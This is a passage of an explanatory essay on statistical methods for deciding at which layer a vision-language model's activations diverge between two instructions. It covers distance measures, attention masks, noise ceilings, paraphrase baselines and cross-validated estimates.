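# Statistical criteria for deciding at which layer a network's activations diverge between two conditions

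## What does it mean to say that two conditions diverge at a layer?

A neural network transforms its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a set of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers often run a network twice, changing only one thing between runs, such as the instruction that accompanies an image, and ask at which layer the activations begin to differ. People tend to interpret the answer as a description of the network's mechanism. If the activations agree up to layer 13 and differ from layer 14 on, then layer 14 seems to be where the instruction starts to affect how the network processes the image.

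Researchers often decide where two conditions diverge by looking at a plot or by using a similarity cutoff that seemed reasonable to them. Statistical criteria replace the cutoff with a rule whose error rate is known. Much of the work on such rules comes from brain-recording research, where the same problem involves time instead of depth, and researchers need to determine how long after a stimulus the responses to two conditions diverge.

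### One photograph, two instructions

A network might be given the same photograph of a crowded railway station twice, once with the instruction "count the people" and once with "describe the lighting". The photograph is the stimulus, the input that stays fixed, and the two instructions are the conditions. "How many people are there?" would be another wording of the first condition.

A vision-language model can handle this task. Such a model usually has three parts: a vision encoder, a language model, and a connector that maps the encoder's output into the language model (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026, *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*). The encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into vectors. The connector turns these vectors into image tokens, which join the text tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single sequence, each at its own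 position. Image tokens usually make up most of the sequence. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2,305 image tokens and about 65 text tokens per prompt in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model whose language part has 36 layers.

At each position the language model keeps a running vector, and each layer adds something to it:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \Delta_l$$

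Part of the addition $\Delta_l$ comes from attention, which brings in a weighted mix of information from other positions, and the rest comes from a computation on the current position alone. The running vector is called the residual stream, as in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that language models store features in small subspaces of this stream and that later layers retrieve them from there. Because each layer adds to the stream, a difference between conditions that enters at layer 3 is still there at layer 4 unless layer 4 cancels it, so measurements at neighbouring layers are far from independent.

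Let $h_l(x, c)$ be the activation at layer $l$ for stimulus $x$ under condition $c$, with $l = 0$ for the input before any layer has run. Each token position has its own activation vector, so researchers have to choose which positions to use. They can use the last token of the prompt, as Palacios and colleagues did when they compared prompts containing an image with prompts containing a caption of it. They can also average over the image tokens or compare them one by one. These choices give different quantities, so "the activations diverge at layer 14" has no definite meaning until the choice is specified.

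### Three ways to measure the difference

The simplest measure compares the two activations for one stimulus directly. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d_l(x) = 1 - \frac{h_l(x, c_1) \cdot h_l(x, c_2)}{\lVert h_l(x, c_1)\rVert \, \lVert h_l(x, c_2)\rVert}$$

The distance $d_l(x)$ is 0 when the two activation vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. Averaging $d_l(x)$ over many images and plotting the average against $l$ gives a depth curve. The divergence layer is the first layer at which the two conditions differ by a stated criterion.

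The other two measures compare the geometry of a whole set of stimuli. A representational dissimilarity matrix holds the distance between every pair of stimuli within one condition:

$$D_l^{c}(i, j) = d\big(h_l(x_i, c),\, h_l(x_j, c)\big)$$

If photographs 1 and 2 lie close together and photograph 3 lies far from both, the matrix records that pattern. To compare two conditions, one builds a matrix for each and correlates their entries. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, who wrote software for this kind of analysis of brain recordings, recommend a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances and so does not assume that the two sets of distances are linearly related. (A reader who turns to that literature should know that "condition" there usually means a single stimulus.)

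Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, rests on a similar idea. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Let $X$ be a table with one row per image and one column per activation dimension at layer $l$ under $c_1$, and let $Y$ be the same table under $c_2$. Subtract from each column its mean. Then

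$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\mathsf T} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, gives a helpful reading of it: each condition has a matrix of similarities between images, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between those two matrices.

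The direct and geometric measures can disagree completely, as in these two invented cases with three images and two-dimensional activations. The last column gives the Spearman rank correlation between the two conditions' dissimilarity matrices, built from Euclidean distances.

| Case | Activations under $c_1$ | Activations under $c_2$ | Mean cosine distance | Linear CKA | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
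| Common shift | (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 2) | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| Rearrangement | (100, 1), (100, 0), (100, −1) | (100, 0), (100, 1), (100, −1) | 0.00003 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

In the first case, the instruction adds the same vector to every image's activation. The cosine distance is large, but subtracting the column means removes the shift, so CKA equals 1. In the second case, all activations share one large component, and the instruction changes only how the images are arranged around it. The cosine distance stays near zero, but both geometric measures drop sharply. The choice of measure can therefore affect where a depth curve bends, or whether it bends at all, even before any statistical criterion is applied.

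The right measure depends on the claim. A direct comparison is enough to test whether the network is in a different state, but testing whether it groups the images differently requires a geometric measure and several images, since geometry here describes how images relate to one another. CKA does not change when one of the two sets of activations is rotated. Kornblith and colleagues wanted that property because they were comparing networks trained from different random starting points, in which dimension 7 of one network has no particular relation to dimension 7 of the other. Two conditions in one network pass through the same weights, so the dimensions do correspond, and a rotation between conditions is a real difference that later layers would respond to but CKA misses.

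The number of stimuli also affects how similar two conditions appear. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any similarity index that is invariant to all invertible linear transformations gives the same value for every full-rank representation at least as wide as the number of stimuli. With 200 photographs and activations thousands of numbers wide, such an index would have the same value at every layer, whatever the instructions were. The theorem doesn't apply to CKA, but the ordinary CKA estimate is still too high when there are few stimuli (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026), which makes the conditions look more alike than they are. An unbiased version removes this inflation.

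Cosine distance between raw activations can depend mostly on a handful of dimensions with very large values. Abhinandan and colleagues found that a few such dimensions dominated a different measure in Qwen3-VL-8B, the size of the change that a question made to each image patch's activations. The standard deviation of that size across patches, divided by its mean, was 6.8 in the raw activations and 0.69 after they put every dimension on a common scale.

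### What the wiring settles in advance

Before measuring anything, one can often work out from the network's design where the two conditions are able to differ.

*Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that the image encoders of PerceptionLM, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL process the image without access to the query. The photograph of the station therefore produces the same activations whatever the instruction, and a depth curve through such an encoder is zero at every layer.

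The exceptions are designs that deliberately feed text into the visual side. Thirukovalluru and colleagues built an encoder in which image patches can draw on the query at every layer. InstructBLIP, an older model, introduces the instruction only at the bridge between the encoder and the language model. *iGVLM* (2026) condenses the instruction into one vector and uses it to adjust the normalization step in every encoder block. In the first and third designs, the conditions can differ from the first encoder layer on.

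In the language model, whether the instruction can affect the image tokens depends on token order. Most such models use causal attention, in which a token can draw on itself and earlier tokens but not on later ones. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the usual order as a system prompt (fixed text that opens every conversation), then the image, then the instruction. With this order, the instruction cannot change the image tokens' vectors. The system prompt and image tokens enter the first layer as the same vectors in both conditions, and each layer computes a token's new vector only from that token and the ones before it, so the vectors remain identical through every layer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) state the general rule in *Scaling Capability in Token Space*: when two sequences begin with the same tokens, the distance between their hidden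 representations is zero at every position before the first differing token.

Abhinandan and colleagues checked this directly with a picture of a living room where football was on the television and a cat was asleep. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B either "What sport is on TV?" or "What is the cat doing?" With the image first, the cosine similarity between the image tokens under the two questions was 1.000 at every layer. With the question first, it fell with depth, reaching 0.825 at the final layer. They offer this single image as an illustration, but one image is nearly enough for the image-first result, because the attention mask prevents image tokens from attending to a question that comes after them.

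Attention masks differ between models, so the mask is worth looking up for each one. PaliGemma is an exception to the causal rule. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, gave it full attention over the image and prompt together, so that image tokens at the front can "lookahead" at the task. But this depends on the input format. *VLM4VLA* (2026), a robotics study, put the image in the fully connected part and the instruction in the causal part, so the image tokens could not attend to the instruction. Gemma-3 falls between causal and full attention. According to Abhinandan and colleagues, who read the masks from the models' code, its attention runs in both directions within an image block, so patches can attend to one another but not to later text.

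| Where one reads the activation | Earliest point at which the conditions can differ |
|---|---|
| Image encoder without text input | Never |
| Image tokens, causal attention, instruction after the image | Never |
| Image tokens, causal attention, instruction before the image | First attention layer |
| Image tokens, full attention over image and prompt | First attention layer |
| Instruction tokens that differ between the conditions | The input, before any layer |
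| Last prompt token, the same token in both conditions | First attention layer |

The last two rows cover the text tokens in the usual prompt, where the image comes first. "Count" and "describe" are different tokens, so their vectors differ before the first layer. The last token of a prompt is often a formatting token that both conditions share. Its vector starts out identical in both conditions, but it can draw on the instruction from the first attention layer on.

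Anything placed before the image, including the system prompt, is part of the comparison. Abhinandan and colleagues compared image-token activations at layer 18 with those for the same image shown alone. When the image came first in the prompt, the cosine similarity was exactly 1.000. Putting a stock system prompt about a helpful assistant before the image lowered the average to 0.91. A study that puts its instructions in the system prompt is therefore measuring something quite different from one that puts them after the image.

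The parts of the prompt must also come in the same order in both conditions. In *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, Gupta and Gandelsman (2026) gave models the same image and question in both orders. On MMStar, a visual reasoning benchmark, InternVL2-8B answered 61.6% of the items correctly with the image first and 35.5% with the question first, and the representations for the two orders diverged sharply in a narrow band of middle layers, even though both prompts asked for exactly the same thing. If the two orders had also carried different instructions, a researcher could easily have attributed the divergence to the instructions.

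### Larger than what, and for which images?

Given the table, testing whether there is any difference at all tells us little more. A network run under deterministic settings gives the same activations for the same input, apart from rounding. If the instruction has no path to a token, the difference at that token should be zero at every layer, and a nonzero value points to a bug or rounding error. If there is a path, some difference will almost always appear at the first layer where the path opens, though it may show up only in the fifth decimal place. The activations therefore first differ at the input, at the first attention layer, or never, and we can tell which from the architecture without running the model.

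When a researcher reports layer 14, the claim must be that the difference there has become large enough to count, which requires something to compare it with. In the living-room example, the cosine of 0.825 between two questions is hard to interpret on its own. If the second question had been "Which sport are they showing?", a rewording of the first, and the cosine had still been 0.825, the figure would reflect the change of words rather than the change of task. Abhinandan and colleagues report a related result. They measured the change that each question made to the image tokens, relative to the image alone, and found that the two changes were 92–96% the same vector. Most of the movement came from the presence of a question, and only about 5% from which question it was. Their layer-18 averages are consistent with this. The cosine with the image alone was 0.91 with only the system prompt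 in front and 0.86 with a question in front as well. A cutoff at 0.9 would separate those two numbers, but nothing justifies choosing 0.9. The comparison needs a baseline from the same network, such as the distance that a change of wording or random seed produces, which is the idea behind a noise ceiling.

The claim also needs a population, meaning the images and wordings for which it is supposed to hold. Two hundred photographs of railway stations with one wording per instruction can support a conclusion about railway stations and those exact words. Whether that conclusion extends to kitchens, or to another wording such as "how many people are there?", depends on how the sample was chosen. For most of their layer-by-layer measurements, Abhinandan and colleagues used 150 questions that the model got right with the question last and wrong with the question first. This choice makes the effect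 easy to see, and they say that the resulting separations illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate an average effect.

The network is deterministic, so the randomness comes from sampling images and wordings from the population. A different sample would have given a somewhat different depth curve, and statistical tests account for that variation.

A null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject. "The instruction makes no difference at layer 14" is a poor one because the network's wiring alone makes it either true or almost certainly false. A useful one would be that, across station photographs, switching the instruction from counting to lighting moves the layer-14 activation no further on average than rewording the counting instruction does.

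A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 means that if switching the task mattered no more than rewording it, a difference at least this large would occur in one sample out of a hundred. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size of the difference. With enough photographs, p will be tiny even if switching the task has only a trivially larger effect than rewording it.

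The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across a set of tests, here one test per layer. Suppose the two conditions don't differ at any of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 language layers. Testing each layer at the 0.05 level gives each a 5% chance of a false positive, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{36}$, or about 84%. Because layers share a residual stream, false positives tend to occur together, so the true figure is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%. A search for the first diverging layer is especially vulnerable because a single false positive at layer 2 makes layer 2 the answer, even if the other 35 tests are correct.

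## Is the difference larger than a change of wording or seed would cause?

Each layer needs its own baseline because the same cosine similarity between the two conditions can mark a large change at one layer and almost none at another. The simplest criterion for a divergence layer, which picks the first layer where similarity falls below a fixed cutoff such as 0.95, doesn't account for this.

### One cutoff at different depths

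Activation vectors get longer as they move through the network, often by several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers (*LayerRoPE*, 2026). Addition alone causes some of this growth. If each of $L$ layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is $L$, so the residual stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), growth can be faster early in training, roughly linear in the number of layers, when the layers write in about the same direction as the original embedding.

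*Under Pressure* (2026), a study of emotional framing in small language models, scores each layer by the Euclidean distance between the mean activations for a condition and for a calm baseline. If every vector at layer 30 is ten times as long as at layer 3, this score will tend to be higher at layer 30 whatever the conditions are.

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the two vectors, but a longer stream is harder to turn. Suppose the stream has length $\sqrt{l}$ at layer $l$ and is identical in both conditions, except that in one of them the layer has just written an extra vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity is then

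$$\frac{\sqrt{l}}{\sqrt{l+1}}$$

which is 0.89 at layer 4 and 0.99 at layer 36. With a cutoff of 0.95, this extra vector counts as a divergence at any layer up to 9 and at no layer after that. One could reply that the cosine is right to discount it, because most models normalize the stream before each block reads it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the next block therefore depends on the direction of the vector far more than on its length. I think this is a good reason to prefer cosine to Euclidean distance, but it gives no reason to put the cutoff at 0.95.

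Activation vectors also lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated ones look alike. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in GPT-2. It was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed to nearly 1 in the last layer. A similarity of 0.95 between two conditions in that layer may therefore be no higher than the similarity between two random words. The pattern varies by model. In several Llama models, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that similarity jumped sharply at the second layer, fell, and then spiked in the last layers.

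*IsoScore* (2021) argues that average cosine similarity doesn't measure how evenly vectors fill the space, and finds that by its own measure later layers are not significantly less even than earlier ones. Using 250,000 random pairs, it also obtained lower average similarities than earlier work, which sometimes used as few as 1,000, so the exact figure of 0.6 is somewhat uncertain. A cosine cutoff still depends on the average cosine, even if that average doesn't measure how evenly the vectors fill the space.

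Finally, the handful of very large dimensions mentioned earlier can push the cosine similarity of two vectors past a cutoff on their own. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), which calls them "rogue" dimensions, split the cosine into the contribution of each dimension and found that they dominate the similarity of any two tokens. For example, suppose two vectors have 4,096 dimensions. One dimension has the value 300 in both vectors, and the other 4,095 have values of about 1 that are unrelated between the two. Their cosine similarity is about $90{,}000 / 94{,}095$, or 0.96, even though they agree on only one dimension. Putting every dimension on a common scale before computing the cosine removes most of this problem.

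When the difference between two conditions grows steadily with depth, the choice of cutoff determines the layer at which they appear to diverge. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, ran three language models and three vision-language models on the same texts or images under two instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They measured the squared distance between the two sets of activations, divided by the squared size of the first set. This ratio was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and grew almost steadily to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. A curve that rises like this crosses almost any cutoff somewhere, and a higher cutoff generally gives a later layer.

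### The noise ceiling

Brain researchers have long needed a baseline of this kind, because two recordings of the brain's response to the same picture never match exactly. Even a perfect model of the brain could not reach a correlation of 1 with such data, and the highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling.

Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling from the differences between people. Each person in the experiment sees the same pictures and yields one dissimilarity matrix. The average of these matrices stands in for the unknown true one. The upper bound is the mean correlation between each person's matrix and this average, which is too high because the average includes that person's own noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. This removes the overlap, but the result is too low because an average over a limited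 number of people is still noisy.

A small calculation shows how the bounds behave. Suppose the matrices of any two people correlate at $r$ and there are $n$ people. If all the matrices have been standardized, then

$$\text{upper} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}}, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (n-2)r}{n-1}}}$$

and the true matrix would correlate with each person's at $\sqrt{r}$. With $r = 0.5$ and five people, the bounds are 0.77 and 0.63, on either side of the true value of 0.71. With twelve people they tighten to 0.74 and 0.68.

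For a network, different wordings of an instruction can replace different people. Suppose the network sees a set of photographs with each of five wordings of the counting instruction, giving one dissimilarity matrix per wording at each layer. Correlating each matrix with the average of the other four gives the lower bound at that layer. Correlating it with the average of four matrices from the lighting instruction gives the value to compare with that bound. Both averages use four matrices because an average of five would be less noisy and would make the two conditions look more alike than they are. If the second correlation is clearly below the first, switching the task has changed the dissimilarities between photographs more than rewording does.

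### What varies when nothing is noisy?

Brain recordings always contain noise, but in a network the researcher has to decide which variation counts as irrelevant. Several obvious candidates produce no variation.

A sampling seed controls which token a model draws after the forward pass (one run of the prompt through all the layers) has produced the probabilities. With frozen weights and a fixed prompt, the seed therefore has no effect on the prompt's activations. Running the station photograph with ten seeds would give a within-condition distance of zero at every layer, which could make any difference between instructions seem remarkable. Seeds do matter when the activations come from text the model has generated, as in *Under Pressure*, which uses activations from the last token of each response.

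*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 responses to each of 150 prompts from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to a prompt and to its paraphrases. Most of the variation in the generated text therefore came from resampling, and rewording lowered the average similarity by only 0.04. This result can mislead if applied to activations on the prompt itself, because resampling doesn't change them and all of the variation comes from rewording.

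A training seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Changing it produces a different network, so it can't add variation within one frozen network. It matters when the claim is about an architecture or a training recipe, for example that models of this kind separate counting from lighting in their middle layers. One should then calculate the whole depth curve for each trained network and see how much the curves differ. Cosine distance between activations from two of these networks would be meaningless, because their dimensions do not correspond.

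Rounding is a subtler case. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of summing 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, but adding each to 1 in turn gives exactly 1. The order may change with the batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together. A 2025 analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies varying batch size as the main reason a deployed model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates as causes.

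Yuan and colleagues ran models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most probable token. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit precision. The effect is so large because the model writes thousands of tokens, and changing one early token can alter everything after it. A single pass over a fixed prompt has no such feedback, so the differences should stay close to the size of the rounding errors. Running the same prompts at two batch sizes is an easy way to check them. Using the same batch size for both conditions also makes sense, since otherwise the rounding error differs systematically between them.

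| Source of variation | Effect on the activations of a fixed prompt in one frozen network |
|---|---|
| Sampling seed | None |
| Training seed | None, since a new seed means a different network |
| Batch size, GPU type, library version | Rounding errors, which are zero if the setup is identical |
| Formatting or wording | Possibly large, because the prompt itself has changed |

That leaves changes to the prompt, where reformatting has a much milder effect than rewording can have. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote computer code in ways that preserved its meaning but changed how it was split into tokens, and compared the activations before and after. In most cases they were most similar in the middle layers and less similar again at the last. Rewording an instruction can change the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B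 five phrasings of one counting instruction. Two led to the correct answer, 10, two to 8 and one to 14. The phrasings already differed before layer 26, where the number one could read out of the residual stream was 10 for two of them and 8 for the other three.

### Computing the gap

Take one photograph, with five wordings of the counting instruction and five of the lighting instruction. This gives ten activation vectors per layer. There are ten ways to pair two counting wordings and ten ways to pair two lighting wordings, which makes 20 within-condition pairs. Pairing each counting wording with each lighting wording gives 25 between-condition pairs. Write $a_1, \dots, a_5$ for the activations under the counting wordings and $b_1, \dots, b_5$ for those under the lighting wordings. For a distance $d$, the gap at that layer is

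$$G = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i,j} d(a_i, b_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{20}\Big[\sum_{i<k} d(a_i, a_k) + \sum_{i<k} d(b_i, b_k)\Big]$$

One then averages $G$ over the photographs and repeats the calculation at every layer.

Consider two layers with these average cosine distances:

| Layer | Between conditions | Within conditions | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 1.1 |
| Q | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 6.0 |

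At layer Q, changing the task moves the activations six times as far as rewording the instruction does, while at layer P it moves them only slightly farther. A cutoff at a distance of 0.035 would nevertheless pick P and miss Q. The gap between the two distances and their ratio are both larger at Q, so either measure would favour it. Gaps are hard to compare across layers, because a gap of 0.005 may mean more in a layer where all vectors are nearly parallel than in one where they spread out. The ratio avoids this problem of scale, but it becomes unstable when the distance caused by rewording is close to zero, which can easily happen in the first layers.

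Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, provides real numbers of this kind. The experiment used a long document that defines the identity of an AI agent, together with seven paraphrases of it and seven documents in the same format that describe other agents. Each document went through Llama 3.1 8B, and the study compared the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24. The original and its paraphrases form 28 pairs, and pairing each of these eight documents with each of the seven others gives 56 more. The results at layer 8 depend heavily on which activations one reads:

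| Activations at layer 8 | Between | Within | Gap | Verdict of a 0.95 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.015 | No divergence |
| Last token only | 0.238 | 0.234 | 0.004 | Divergence |

The cutoff gives the wrong answer for both the average over all tokens and the last token. With the average, all the similarities were high, but every pair of documents about different agents was further apart than every pair of paraphrases. With the last token, a document about another agent was hardly further away than a paraphrase, and in documents cut to 512 tokens it was slightly closer (0.747 against 0.761).

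Vasilenko also reports p-values as small as $10^{-36}$, but these can't be taken at face value because the test treats the 84 distances as independent. The distances come from only 15 documents, each of which appears in many pairs. The 45 distances from ten wordings aren't independent either, so a permutation test has to shuffle the wordings rather than individual distances.

The within-condition distance also changes with depth, so it must be measured at the same layer as the between-condition distance. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that paraphrases have dissimilar activations in early layers, where the network still mostly represents the words, and much more similar ones in the central layers. A single baseline averaged over the whole network would be too low for the early layers and produce false divergences there. Late layers may need a separate check.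 In examples from *Hallucination-R1* (2026) where a paraphrase turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model's preference between the two answers changed noticeably only in the later layers.

Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) measured a similar gap in brain activity. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, they showed 31 people pictures of objects, each followed by a distracting pattern after either 17 or 600 milliseconds, and trained classifiers to recognize the object from the brain's electrical activity. Recognition was only modestly better with the later pattern, but accuracy dropped sharply when a classifier trained in one condition was tested in the other. The difference between within-condition and across-condition accuracy was significant from 120 milliseconds after the picture appeared and largest at 200. One can make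 the same comparison at each layer of a network by training a classifier to recognize the photograph's content under one wording of an instruction, then testing it on another wording of the same instruction and on a wording of the other instruction.

An apparent effect can also disappear when it is compared with a baseline. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared the geometry of activations between prompts about attitudes and token-control prompts, at five depths in each model. Any separation between the two was specific to one model and unstable across depth. But this is weak evidence of no difference, because each dissimilarity matrix had only six distinct entries, and a rank correlation over six numbers is very coarse.

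### A distance that averages to zero

With several wordings per condition, it is tempting to skip the pairs, average the activations within each condition and measure the distance between the two averages. This estimate is biased upward. To see why, write each activation as a condition mean plus a deviation that depends on the wording:

$$a_i = \mu_a + \varepsilon_i, \qquad b_j = \mu_b + \eta_j$$

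The deviations have mean zero and are independent from one wording to the next. Let $\delta = \mu_a - \mu_b$ be the systematic difference between the conditions, and let $V_a$ and $V_b$ be the variances of the deviations, summed over all dimensions. With $n$ wordings per condition,

$$E\,\lVert \bar a - \bar b \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 + \frac{V_a + V_b}{n}$$

The second term is positive even when $\delta$ is zero. Squaring makes every random deviation positive, so deviations in different dimensions add up instead of canceling.

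The bias can be large when there are thousands of dimensions. If there are 4,096 dimensions and rewording shifts each one independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, then $V_a$ and $V_b$ are both about 41. With five wordings per condition, the expected squared distance is about 16.4, even if the two conditions have the same mean. The bias also varies between layers, because a residual stream with a larger norm usually has larger deviations. The squared distance between averages can therefore rise steadily with depth even if the network does not distinguish between the two tasks.

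Cross-validation removes the bias. Split the wordings of each condition into two groups and calculate the difference between the condition averages in each group separately. Call the results $\hat\delta_1 = \delta + e_1$ and $\hat\delta_2 = \delta + e_2$. Instead of squaring one of them, take their inner product:

$$E\,\langle \hat\delta_1, \hat\delta_2 \rangle = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \langle \delta, E\,e_2 \rangle + \langle E\,e_1, \delta \rangle + E\,\langle e_1, e_2 \rangle = \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

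The two middle terms vanish because the errors have mean zero, and the last term vanishes because the groups share no wordings, so their errors are independent. If the conditions do not differ systematically, the expected value is zero. In the example above, splitting the five wordings into groups of two and three gives values scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5, whereas the plain estimate would be around 16.4.

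Individual cross-validated estimates can be negative, even though a true distance never is. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, describe these estimates as symmetric around zero when the true distance is zero, so the negative values offset the positive ones on average. Rounding the negative values up to zero biases the average upward again.

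Nili and colleagues mention another way to correct a biased distance, which is to subtract the distance to expect between repetitions of the same stimulus. The gap does this with wordings in place of repetitions, and for squared Euclidean distance the two methods agree exactly. Averaging the inner product over every possible way of splitting the wordings gives

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \langle a_i, a_k \rangle + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \langle b_i, b_k \rangle - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \langle a_i, b_j \rangle$$

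and expanding the squares in the formula for $G$ gives the same expression. It also covers cosine distance, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is twice their cosine distance. The gap in cosine distance is therefore an unbiased estimate of half the squared distance between the condition means, once every activation has been scaled to length 1. It responds only to a difference in means. If the counting wordings scattered more widely than the lighting wordings around the same centre, the expected gap would still be zero.

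### Which paraphrases count?

The method's weakness is that its result depends on which wordings the researcher chooses. Five counting instructions that differ by a word or two will produce nearly identical activations, so the within-condition distance will be tiny and the conditions will seem to diverge early. If the instructions range from "count the people" to a paragraph of polite explanation, the within-condition distance will be large and the conditions may never seem to diverge. At layer Q above, a broader set of wordings could easily raise the within-condition distance from 0.005 to 0.028 and remove most of the gap.

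Cheng and Kriegeskorte's results show that the gap can depend heavily on which prompts are counted as wordings of the same instruction. Changing "What emotion does this text express?" to "Does this text express joy?" moved the activations more than changing a question about the topic to a question about the emotion. Both questions in the first pair are about emotion, but one is open and the other asks for a yes or no. A researcher who treated them as two wordings of one instruction would find a larger distance within conditions than between them, and so a negative gap. Of the kinds of instruction pairs compared, the smallest change came from replacing "joy" with "sadness" in the yes-or-no question, even though this reverses many of the correct answers.

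The claim being tested determines whether a question's format counts as part of the task or as wording, but there is some evidence that networks handle changes in format and wording differently. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced activations at the text tokens to find out whether a model's answer drew on information held there or in the image tokens. Four extra paraphrases per task left the information's route largely unchanged, but switching from multiple-choice to open answers changed it for one of the tasks, object recognition. This suggests keeping the answer format fixed within and across conditions, unless the format is under study.

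Paraphrases that change the model's answer are harder to deal with. In the repeated-token study, all five phrasings asked for the same count, but the model gave three different answers. Dropping the phrasings that fail makes the remaining ones more alike and moves the divergence layer earlier, while keeping them includes the model's mistakes in the baseline. Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it before seeing the depth curve. Vasilenko put the experimental plan in a public repository before collecting the data, kept the paraphrases within 15% of the original's length and had a human check that they meant the same thing. Reporting the result for both a narrow and a broad set of wordings would also show readers how far the layer moves.

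Using the same sentence frames in both conditions helps keep the sets comparable. For example, "Looking at the image, count the people" has a counterpart in "Looking at the image, describe the lighting". However, five of the 25 between-condition pairs then share a frame, while none of the 20 within-condition pairs do. The shared frame makes those five pairs more alike, so the measured gap is smaller than the true one. Excluding those five pairs removes this bias and leaves 20 pairs on each side.

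### The one-wording problem

Many images cannot make up for having only one wording per instruction. Suppose a study uses a single counting instruction and a single lighting instruction. For each photograph $x$, the difference between the two activations is

$$a(x) - b(x) = \tau + \omega + \nu(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the effect of the task, $\omega$ is the effect of these particular words and $\nu(x)$ varies from photograph to photograph with mean zero. Averaging over more photographs shrinks the last term. It does nothing to $\omega$, which is the same in every photograph, so the average settles on $\tau + \omega$, and no analysis of those data can tell how much of the sum belongs to each part. If the task has no effect at all, a test across photographs will still reject the hypothesis of no difference, with a p-value that shrinks as the photographs accumulate.

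Cross-validation doesn't help if one splits the photographs instead of the wordings. Both halves then contain the same wording effect $\omega$, so the expected inner product is $\lVert \tau + \omega \rVert^2$. Schütt and colleagues point out that in brain experiments, a conclusion extends to new stimuli only if the analysis treats the stimuli as a random sample, however many people took part. Wordings also need to be treated as a random sample, which later means resampling them together with the stimuli.

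Cheng and Kriegeskorte's main comparison used more than a thousand stimuli in most datasets but only one wording for each open question. In two settings, they separately tested paraphrases by fitting a transformation from the activations under one question to those under a paraphrase of the other. They then checked how well it predicted the activations under the other question's original wording. In Llama-3-8B, with topic and emotion questions about short stories, it predicted them nearly as well as a transformation fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, with scene and style questions about images, it came close only in the deeper layers. A study of LLaVA-OneVision that used one wording per question could therefore easily report a divergence in the early layers that was caused by the phrasing.

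The remedy is cheap compared with collecting more images. With $K$ wordings per condition and $N$ photographs, the expected squared error of the average difference is roughly

$$\frac{2W}{K} + \frac{U}{N}$$

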